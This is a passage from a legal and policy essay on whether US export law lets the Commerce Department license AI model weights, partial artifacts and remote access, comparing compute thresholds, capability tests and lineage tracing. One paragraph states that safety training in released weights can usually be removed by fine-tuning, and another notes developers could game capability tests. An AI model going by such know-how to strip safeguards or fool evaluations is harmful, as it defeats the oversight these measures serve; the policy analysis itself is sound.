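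The strongest argument for the method is speed. The 2025 rule on weights gave exporters four months to prepare, but the 2026 letter took models off the market within five hours, three days after their release. If a developer had released a dangerous model, even a few weeks of public comment would be too long, and publishing the details of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Commerce could also reverse course quickly. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the two weeks between the first and second letters as proof of diligence.

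Those advantages would justify a short emergency order better than one with no end date. Commerce could also keep them while explaining its decision to the company, if not to the public, and publishing a standard once the emergency has passed. Rozenshtein fairly called the letter "standardless". Other developers could see that Commerce objected to two named products, but not which ability or safeguard weakness would bring them a similar letter. The 2025 entry was imperfect, but a developer could at least calculate whether it applied.

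Without a published standard, other companies had reason to consult the government before releasing a model. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. Nobody has reported a licence requirement for GPT-5.6. Two competing developers thus released models to approved lists within the same month, although Congress had passed no law requiring approval.

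Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that private letters to single companies were increasingly replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic takes a similar position. It supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear technical grounds. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader change from controlling things such as weights and chips to deciding who may use a model and for what purpose. The list of approved partners in the June 26 letter fits that description.

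Commerce has a more public option. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, so that all developers could read the same definition. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reviewed the dispute on July 31 and gave lawmakers three options, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*: closer oversight, new legislation or waiting for the courts. Waiting for the courts was no longer an option for the June letter, because Legion had already dropped its case.

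## Can an agency license AI components without a new statute?

Legion's case ended before a judge could decide whether Commerce had the power it used in its June 2026 letter. Commerce relied on ECRA for that letter and for the 2025 rule on weights, so the answer depends mostly on how far ECRA extends. Commerce's authority is strongest over weights sent abroad, and the same reasoning probably covers checkpoints and adapters. It is weakest over a foreign customer's remote use of a model and the answers the customer receives.

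ECRA covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It gives Commerce no power over the training of a model or over a sale of weights between two American companies in Texas. An agency would need another statute to license those. Mark and Scher concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for training models, releasing weights or selling online access.

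### Weights as technology

ECRA lets Commerce control an "item", which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) defines as "a commodity, software, or technology". In 2025, BIS classified weights as technology, which ECRA defines to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Weights are information, so treating them as technology under this definition requires identifying the item they are necessary for.

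The most likely item is the working AI model. A model running on a computer is software, and nobody can use it without its weights. This reasoning is a little circular because the weights make up most of the model, so they count as both part of the item and the information needed to use it. ECRA does not rule out this overlap, since an item can itself be technology. The chips that run the model are less likely to be the item because they work just as well with other weights.

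In June 2026 Commerce was more worried about hacking tools that someone could build with a model's help. If those tools are the item, the word "necessary" is hard to satisfy, because people wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) long before such models existed, even though a model may make writing them much easier. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces it to 1996 or earlier, when it presumably meant engineering models.

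A court might instead decide that weights are software, a word that ECRA does not define. Software ordinarily means instructions for a computer, and weights are the numbers those instructions work on, so the word fits the code better than the weights. The classification hardly matters for a file that leaves the country, because sending any item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, so Commerce's authority is firmest there. Inside the United States, ECRA treats only the release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export. Weights classified as software would resemble object code more than source code, because people cannot read them, so a foreign engineer in California could probably open the file without a licence.

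The definition of technology also makes it easier to license partial artifacts, because it covers information necessary to develop or produce an item as well as to use one. A developer needs the base model to produce the assistant trained from it, and a user needs the adapter to run the adapted version. One file from a model whose weights are split into thirty would qualify in the same way. Commerce would therefore not have to show that a checkpoint is nearly a finished model, whereas ATF had to argue about the meaning of "frame" to cover much less.

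On this reading, training data and an engineer's notes would be technology too. Congress limited Commerce's power over this wide category in ECRA's statement of policy, which allows export controls only "to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, or to serve foreign policy and international obligations. Congress added that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign sources, and it required a process for checking whether comparable foreign items would make a control ineffective. Commerce could therefore more easily justify controlling a late checkpoint of a leading model than a base model that is no better than one a Chinese company has already published.

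### The process for emerging technology

Lutnick's letter cited section 4817, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on certain other control lists. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code listed no amendments to that section, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*.

Section 4817 first requires the President to lead an interagency process with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify these technologies. The agencies must draw on public and classified information and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American work on it, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must "include a notice and comment period". Commerce then sets controls on the identified technology, either by publishing regulations or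 through interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

Section 4817 therefore expressly allows a letter, but only about a technology the agencies have identified. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had not gone through interagency review, and Commerce has not pointed to any public comment period on models like Fable 5. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove the comment requirement, because that requirement is in section 4817 itself.

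The text applies interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which is the interagency step. Commerce could fairly reply that in an emergency, an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for the whole process to finish, but the text still requires identification. Commerce could also say that the agencies had already identified AI, because in 2018 it asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. But asking the public about AI in general is not the same as making a finding about particular models that did not exist for almost another eight years.

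Commerce may not need section 4817. ECRA's general powers to require licences and to notify people individually by letter are not restricted to emerging technology, and together they are probably enough to control copies of model weights sent abroad. They direct the Secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy, so Commerce would have to argue that this requirement applies to the system for sending letters rather than to each letter.

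Section 4817 also lists transactions for which Commerce need not require a licence, including the sale of a finished item with its associated technology if the seller makes both generally available to its customers. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Congress had neither required nor forbidden Commerce to control it.

### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which BIS created in 2021 through an interim final rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The section covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. Its general prohibition, set out in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item is intended for a military-intelligence use or user in a listed country. Lutnick used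 the part of the section that lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter, based on risk alone.

A military-intelligence user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed forces or national guard. BIS defines a military-intelligence use as developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on certain military lists in support of such a user. Searching civilian software for flaws would probably not meet that definition, so Commerce has a better argument based on who might get the model. Akin Gump's *BIS Has New Authorities to Impose Controls over Activities of US Persons* lists ten countries under the companion rule on services: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

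Commerce would justify a worldwide requirement by arguing that a customer in Canada can pass an item on to someone in another country. This is a strong argument for weights, because a single leaked copy is enough to defeat the control, and it is hard to predict from the first recipient's country where the file will end up. The argument is much weaker for an online service, because its customers have no file to pass on. They can share an account or forward answers, but the company can close the account.

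The section lets BIS require licences for "specific" exports, and a requirement covering every foreign person is hard to call specific. Mayer Brown thinks the public record on the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but it calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. If a general possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could use the section to require a worldwide licence for almost any product that a spy might find useful, and the list of countries would serve no purpose.

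Commerce has a better power for keeping such users away from a model. Since 2021, BIS has required Americans and American companies to get a licence before supporting a military-intelligence user in a listed country, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. As Akin Gump explains, support includes performing any contract or service that the provider knows may help the user. In December 2022, Congress widened the underlying power from foreign military intelligence services to "military, security, or intelligence services". BIS's proposed *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have added controls on users that support foreign militaries, and a companion proposal covered foreign security services.

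Anthropic already needs a licence to knowingly answer questions from a Chinese military-intelligence unit, whether or not answering is an export. BIS can also impose licence requirements of this kind by public rule, as it did in October 2022, when it informed all Americans that they needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China.

The power over services, though, covers only those related to foreign military, security and intelligence services, nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, and foreign maritime nuclear projects. It does not cover helping a Canadian programmer write lawful software. A court could infer that Congress meant to leave other services unregulated, which counts against treating every use of a model by a foreigner as an export.

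### Whether remote use is an export

Emailing model weights from the United States to Toronto is an export. When a programmer in Toronto queries a model on a server in Virginia, the weights do not move, so the Commerce Department needs a separate reason to call the query an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent years explaining why this kind of remote access was not an export.

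In a 2009 advisory opinion, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also cites a 2011 opinion, and reported in June 2026 that industry relied widely on all three opinions and that they were still on BIS's website.

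For foreign users inside the United States, the test is whether the company has released technology to them. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable 5, whose users saw only its answers, and finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release.

Commerce would most likely argue that access to a model gradually releases the model itself, because users can distill it. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by analogy to object code. A skilled person can, with effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make chat access a release.

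That analogy has limits. The object-code exception applies only inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is an export. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, so the risk is not just theoretical. A better answer is that distillation produces a new model with new weights, which the customer trains, while the original weights stay on the server. BIS took roughly this view in its 2025 rule, which controlled some distilled models but not ordinary online access. The risk also comes from people who send enormous numbers of questions, so it does not justify requiring a licence for someone who sends ten.

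Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model. If an answer contains information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, then showing it to a foreigner releases that information. This theory avoids the problem of access, because the company plainly sends the answer. It also fits existing law for a narrow set of answers. An American engineer who emails controlled technology to a client abroad needs a licence, and it is hard to see why that should change if a model wrote the email.

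The theory does not support a licence for the whole model, however. An engineer who knows controlled technology needs a licence to disclose it to foreigners, but not to talk to them about anything else. According to the Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter did not mention individual outputs. A restriction on everyone who might receive a future answer also looks like a restriction on potential access, because the answer does not exist yet. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, that the company's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

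The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. A bill that one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that already exists. BIS's own conduct is better evidence. According to WilmerHale, the agency had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change.

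### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS went ahead without the bill. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. On November 19, 2026, an interim final rule added section 744.24 to the EAR to restrict this. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. That is the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres,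 so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among sites.

BIS attached the requirement to the chips, which are plainly items. It also relied on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes "a change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting chips it already owns to a Chinese company and exceeds the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this applies to chips installed before the rule. BIS can also impose the requirement by individual notice.

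The rule affects some AI models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers also need a licence when a data centre uses the chips to train or supply models for the covered companies. A cloud company in Singapore that ran a model for Chinese customers could therefore fall under the rule, regardless of the model or who owned its weights. A developer serving the same customers from Virginia apparently would not, because its chips have not left the United States and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. So even if the rule is valid, it does not support the June letter's treatment of access to a model as an export.

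WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule. It argues that the agency is regulating the service that foreign companies provide as well as the hardware, and that the exceptions and thresholds concern how much computing a customer may use. BIS has a reasonable answer in the text of ECRA for chips whose use changes abroad. Its authority is harder to defend for a data centre whose customers have not changed. Under the rule, operators that already serve covered companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, but WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

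BIS also claims that part of the restriction is old because its October 2023 rule, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, already applied to computing provided to such companies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). But BIS wrote in 2023 that it was concerned about rented computing and was still evaluating how to respond through regulation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) quotes that statement and reasonably reads it as an admission that the rules did not yet cover the practice.

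### How a court would test the authority

Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes for themselves and treated an agency's long and consistent view only as evidence, as in the ghost-gun case. This works against Commerce on remote access, because the consistent view is the one in the opinions of 2009 to 2014. The record on weights is short, but BIS has not had to abandon an earlier position.

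Judges also respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency. Section 4817 tells the Secretary to establish "appropriate" controls, so a court would probably let Commerce decide how strict a licence requirement should be. Commerce probably has less discretion over the meaning of "export", because Congress defined the term.

ECRA exempts Commerce's export functions from section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to most agencies and directs reviewing courts to decide questions of law. The Court based *Loper Bright* largely on that section, so the government could argue that the decision does not cover export controls. It would probably lose, because the Court also relied on a much older understanding of the judge's role, and ECRA does not direct courts to defer. But the exemption also removes the ordinary right to sue over an agency's action and judges' ordinary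 power to strike down arbitrary decisions.

A plaintiff like Legion can bring only constitutional claims or argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers. In a 2025 case about a licence for storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court limited the second argument to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. Commerce's action might therefore survive a challenge even if it relied on a mistaken but arguable reading of "release" or failed to consult other departments.

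A company could also ignore the letter and challenge it when the government brought a case. Under ECRA, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation. A service with millions of foreign users could quickly commit many violations, so a developer has a strong incentive to comply first and negotiate.

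Challengers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before claiming a power of vast economic and political significance. Signs of such a claim include finding a new power in an old statute and acting on a subject that Congress has been debating without result. Mark and Scher rely on this doctrine, among other rules, for their conclusion.

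The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never used it in national security or foreign policy cases, where Congress usually intends to give the President discretion. In February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts used the doctrine in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and Kavanaugh dissented. There is therefore no majority for either applying the doctrine to foreign trade or exempting foreign trade from it.

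The major questions doctrine would pose little obstacle to a licence requirement for sending weights abroad. Congress enacted ECRA mainly to license exports of sensitive technology, and only the technology is new. A licence requirement for remote access would be more vulnerable to challenge under the doctrine, because Commerce would be claiming power over an industry with hundreds of millions of users, based on a reading of the statute it had disclaimed for years, while Congress was considering a bill to grant the same power.

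### The limit on informational materials

One prohibition in ECRA might help a challenger. Section 4813(b) bars Commerce from using ECRA to control the export of anything that section 203(b) of IEEPA protects from regulation, including "information or informational materials" such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. Harvard Law Review treats export control as lacking this limit, but section 4813(b) brings it into ECRA, and section 4817 repeats it for emerging technology.

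Legion argued that both the model and its answers were informational materials. An answer in plain English looks much like a publication. Weights are certainly information, but they are harder to fit into the category because people run them rather than read them. Taken literally, the protection for informational materials would defeat nearly all of ECRA's controls on technology, since technology is by definition information. Courts are unlikely to think Congress created these controls and cancelled most of them in the same statute.

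IEEPA's protection for informational materials does not cover exports that the government controlled for national security under the Export Administration Act of 1979. ECRA repealed most of that act in 2018, and it is unsettled whether ECRA's own controls now take its place in the exception. If they do, Commerce could avoid IEEPA's limit by controlling weights for national security reasons. The Treasury Department, which enforces sanctions under IEEPA, also protects only materials that already exist. Under that test, finished weights would be protected and an answer that a model writes on request would not, although one would expect a rule about publications to do the opposite.

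IEEPA could be a separate basis for restricting access. It covers transactions, not just exports, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the President would have to rely on a declared national emergency, and the protection for informational materials would apply directly. The emergency order on information technology, discussed in Harvard Law Review as a possible basis, was designed for imports from foreign adversaries, so it fits poorly with a ban on exports to everyone.

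### A temporary classification by rule

Commerce can lawfully control weights almost as quickly as by letter if it uses 0Y521, as Mayer Brown suggested. This temporary category holds items that the government wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, such as E for technology or D for software. BIS adds an item by publishing a rule, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments. The item then needs a licence for every destination except Canada. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it put software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images under 0D521.

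The exemption in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue the rule without first taking public comments, though the President would have to notify the two congressional committees. The rule could also name checkpoints and adapters. BIS would have to reconsider the rule by its expiry date, which Lutnick's "until further notice" did not require.

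Publishing a rule under 0Y521 would not restrict remote access, because a classification determines which items BIS controls, not what counts as exporting them. If BIS classified a model's weights under 0E521, the developer would need a licence to send the file to London, but a customer there could still query the model remotely.

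## When is a partial or modified model close enough to a finished one to be licensed?

A temporary rule under 0Y521 could name checkpoints and adapters, but BIS would still have to decide which ones to cover. Every large training run produces checkpoints, and a student can make an adapter on a rented computer. ATF had the same problem with gun parts and addressed it with eight "readily" factors, including time, skill, tools and money. No agency appears to have applied such factors to AI, but the figures on Olmo 3 are detailed enough to make an attempt possible.

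### The cost of finishing six artifacts

To judge how far an artifact is from completion, an agency needs a finished model to compare it with. One example is the conversational version of the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the shared base took 1,120,912 chip-hours, including a first round of supervised fine-tuning, and that the remaining steps to the conversational version took another 7,128. Ettinger and colleagues ran each trial of that first round on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 9,200 chip-hours. Turning the base model into the finished assistant therefore takes about 16,300 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $33,000, about 1.5% of the cost of the base model.

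The table uses the same price and assumes that whoever finishes the artifact has a tested method and gets it right the first time.

| Artifact | Work left | Computing and cost | Time | Other parts needed | Readily finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Post-training | 16,300 chip-hours, $33,000 | 3 days on 256 chips | Example data and code, both public | By a company, yes; by a novice, no |
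| Checkpoint halfway through pre-training | The other half, then all later stages | 600,000 chip-hours, $1.2 million | 24 days on 1,024 chips | Pre-training data | No, unless a weaker model will do |
| Adapter alone | Combining it with its base model | Almost none | Minutes | The exact base model | Yes if the base model is public, otherwise no |
| Compressed copy | None | None | None | A good graphics card | Already finished |
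| One weight file out of 30 | Obtaining or retraining the rest | No published figure | No published figure | The other 29 files | No |
| Training dataset with code | All of the training | 1.13 million chip-hours, $2.3 million | 46 days on 1,024 chips | A large computing cluster | No |

The base model is the hardest of these to classify. A novice finished the Polymer80 pistol kit in 21 minutes with common tools. Finishing a base model takes three days on 256 H100 chips, which no novice owns but anyone with $33,000 can rent. Whether the base model is close enough to a finished one therefore depends on whose effort the agency considers. Congress wrote the Gun Control Act to keep guns from ordinary criminals, so a novice with common tools is a sensible benchmark for gun kits. Export controls mainly concern foreign governments and companies, for which $33,000 and three days are trivial.

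Larger models cost more to finish. Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on about 5.7 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), which comes to 1.1 × 10^24 operations by BIS's formula of six operations per weight per token. A model at the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 90 times as many. If the cost of finishing rose in proportion, finishing a base model of that size would cost about $3 million. A reasoning model would cost more, since Morrison and colleagues counted 96,561 chip-hours of further post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, about 14 times as many as for the conversational version.

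Skill matters more than these figures suggest. Experiments, failed runs and other development work used 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours that went into the Olmo 3 family. The share was above 91% in every post-training stage, so the developers spent at least ten chip-hours on this work for each one spent on a final run. A team without a tested method could expect to spend more than $350,000 instead of $33,000. Ettinger and colleagues published their method, so the next team can skip most of those trials. Published training code helps in the same way as the jig that comes with an unfinished receiver, but it also helps people finish base models from other developers. A base model can therefore become easier to finish when someone else publishes a better method, even if its file hasn't changed.

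The cost of finishing a checkpoint falls steadily as training goes on. One saved 95% of the way through pre-training would need about $260,000 of further work, compared with $1.2 million for one saved halfway. But the holder could skip the rest of pre-training and go straight to post-training for about $33,000, which would produce a weaker assistant. An agency could measure how much weaker, because Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints. The end of pre-training is also partly the developer's choice. The schedule for the 32-billion-weight model covered 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped at 5.5 trillion, so the base model in the table is itself a checkpoint saved 93% of the way through the original plan.

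Whether an adapter is close enough to a finished model depends almost entirely on whether its base model is available. Combining a rank-16 adapter with one matrix of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 540 million operations, and a laptop could do hundreds of these in under a minute. An adapter for a public base model is therefore practically a finished model. If the base model is secret, the adapter is useless, and retraining the base model from scratch wouldn't help because the new weights would be different. Adapters for public models are also cheap to replace. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes training rank-16 adapters on eight H100 chips, with 5,000 example conversations that cost about $75 to generate. Refusing a licence for such an adapter would achieve little, though an adapter trained on rare or secret data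 would be harder to replace.

A compressed copy needs no work. The cost of completing a single weight file can be bounded only roughly, between nothing, if somebody sends the holder the other 29 files, and $2.3 million, if the holder has to train a new model. Retraining one missing file out of 30 would probably cost more than a thirtieth of the original run for the same number of tokens, because each token still has to pass through the whole model. The factors therefore give a sensible result for subsets only if the agency adds up everything the recipient already has.

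The dataset with code is furthest from a finished model, but it may save a competitor the most. Its holder still has to pay for the whole final run, $2.3 million in this case, but does not have to repeat the 6.85 million chip-hours of development work, worth about $13.7 million. That development total covers both sizes of Olmo 3 and all their versions. The proportions may be similar at leading companies, since Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs use only 10% to 23% of research computing at three of them. ATF's factors measure how much work remains, so they rank this package last even though most of the expensive work is already done.

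### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

The Supreme Court could call an unfinished kit a weapon because the kit had an obvious purpose. Purpose also limited ATF's power, since the Act does not cover an industrial tool that fires a projectile with an explosive charge, as a pistol does, but is not an instrument of combat.

A general-purpose model has no single function of this kind. The same weights can draft a contract, explain a poem and find a flaw in a web browser. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, do not list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, because the Commission did not think a precise list was feasible. The guidelines use purpose mainly to exclude models. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose,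 even if its training took 10^24 operations.

A model's capability also grows gradually, unlike a pistol frame, which becomes usable within minutes once its plastic tabs are removed. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training, raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and by 5 or 6 on tests of complex reasoning. An agency could require a licence above a certain score, but a model just below that score would be nearly as useful as one just above it.

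A model can also gain abilities after its release, without any change to its weights, when users connect it to web search, programs that run code, or software that lets it work through a long task in many steps. A model that fell short of a licensing standard in January could meet it in June because someone had written better software around it. Gun kits are different, because better tools shorten the work without changing the finished pistol. The Commission partly allows for this by advising developers who dispute a model's classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

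Safeguards make it unclear which version of a model is closer to finished. Recent studies generally find that safeguards trained into released weights are not durable, because someone with the weights can usually remove them by further training, though some methods make this harder. If an agency is concerned about models that will help with cyberattacks, then a released assistant that refuses to help is an unfinished version of such a model, and often a readily convertible one. A base model has usually had no training in refusing, so it may need less work to become dangerous than the commercial product does, and in that sense can be closer to finished.

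An agency that bases licensing on how much work remains must therefore still decide what the finished item is and who is finishing it. Regulators have mostly tried to avoid these questions by looking instead at how much computing went into a model, what it can do, or which model it came from.

### Counting training operations

A compute threshold like the one in the 2025 US rule is harder to challenge as vague than ATF's factors, but supporters of such thresholds have usually wanted them for a more modest purpose than licensing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to trigger further evaluation of a model, not as the sole basis for deciding which rules apply to it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats them as a way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny through reporting and evaluations.

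The amount of computing used to train a model is only a proxy for its ability, as BIS acknowledged in 2025, and sometimes a loose one. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is about the same size as the larger Olmo 3, but Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it was trained on about six times as many tokens, and so with about six times as many operations. Its reasoning version scored 95.4% on MATH, against Olmo 3's 96.2%, and 90.2% on a coding test, against Olmo 3's 83.3%. A threshold set between their operation counts would have required a licence for Qwen but not for Olmo 3, although the two models are similar.

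Counts of training operations are also inexact. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* points to technical uncertainty about how to calculate them, and warns that developers might focus on staying under the threshold instead of reducing risk. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of their estimate. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

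The computation used in reinforcement learning is especially hard to count. During this stage of Olmo 3's reasoning version, the part of the system that updates the weights processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 3.6 × 10^21 operations, about 0.3% of the base model's total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts one pass through the model to generate the answers and another to evaluate them with a reference model. Each pass takes two operations per weight per token, bringing the total to 6 × 10^21, or about 0.5%. But measured in chip-hours, the reasoning version's post-training took 8.6% as much as the base model. Most of those hours went to generating answers one token at a time, and the chips that updated the weights were idle about 75% of the time. If a rule did not specify the unit, estimates could therefore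 differ by a factor of more than fifteen.

The 2025 US rule did not cover a checkpoint saved just below the threshold. The European Commission's notification rules partly address this problem. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it may learn this before training begins because developers plan their computing in advance. A licensing agency could similarly cover every checkpoint from a run that the developer expects to pass the threshold. The developer would then need a licence to send even an early, weak checkpoint abroad, and would have to prove its plans had changed if it stopped the run early.

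Developers cannot avoid a compute threshold by splitting up the work if the agency adds up the computing over the model's whole history. When a developer merges several sets of weights, or starts from existing ones, the Commission counts the training of those weights too. It also counts the computing used to generate training data that is not public, including discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. It does not count the training of a parent model used in distillation, whereas the 2025 US rule sometimes did. The count depends on the developer's records, and a company that receives partly trained weights from a secretive partner may not know the total.

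A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a threshold like the EU's would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A notification system could manage that number. If each model, checkpoint and adapter needed its own licence, the agency would need far more staff or a much higher threshold.

### Measuring what a model can do

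Measuring capability directly avoids the problem of two equally able models falling on opposite sides of a compute threshold. But a model in development is hard to test, even for its own developers. Ettinger and colleagues had to build a new set of tests for Olmo 3 because small models scored no better than chance on some existing ones, while others stop being informative once the best models' error rates approach that of the answer key. They used 23,000 scores from 70 other models to group similar tests, and dropped those too noisy to guide decisions. They wanted accurate results, but a developer trying to avoid a licence would have a reason to aim for low scores.

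Partial artifacts are also hard to test. An adapter or a single weight file cannot answer any questions by itself, so it scores zero. A base model's score depends on how much help the tester gives it, such as worked examples in the prompt or some post-training. An agency would have to specify how much help the tester may give, and so would again have to decide what counts as readily finished.

For AI, though, the agency could set a numerical limit. For example, testers could use up to 2% of a model's original training compute for post-training and then test the result. For Olmo 3, that would be about 22,000 chip-hours, which would cost $45,000 and is enough to turn the base model into the conversational version. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it would cost about $4 million, which is expensive for an agency but not for a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.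 The developer would know in advance what the test involved, whereas a kit maker can't learn this from ATF's open-ended list.

A capability test without a stated budget and score is more open to a vagueness challenge than a compute threshold. The AI Act refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. The Act deals with the uncertainty by combining the two methods. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe enough to leave out of the category.

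Vague words can become clearer as courts apply them. When ATF defended its use of "readily", it cited rulings from as early as 1973 that upheld the same word in machinegun law. Courts have no comparable record on what counts as a dangerous level of capability in an AI model, so the first developers to face such a test would have little guidance beyond the agency's own text.

A developer could evade a capability test by splitting its product, but not by splitting the training among several companies, because the model's result would be the same. For example, it could release a model that falls just short of the test's threshold and separately publish the software that makes up the difference, or train two specialised models that each pass only half of the test. An agency could respond by testing models together with commonly available tools, but it would have to repeat the tests as the tools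 improved.

### Tracing a model to its parent

An agency could also ask whether an artifact comes from a model that already needs a licence. This method suits adapters, compressed copies and weight files better than the other two, because their importance comes from the model they belong to. The 2025 US rule took this approach to modified versions of weights trained abroad, and set no minimum for how much of the parent had to remain. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do include a limit, but its purpose is to determine when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a "provider". The Act puts duties on providers, usually the model's developers, and does not require a licence to release a general-purpose model.

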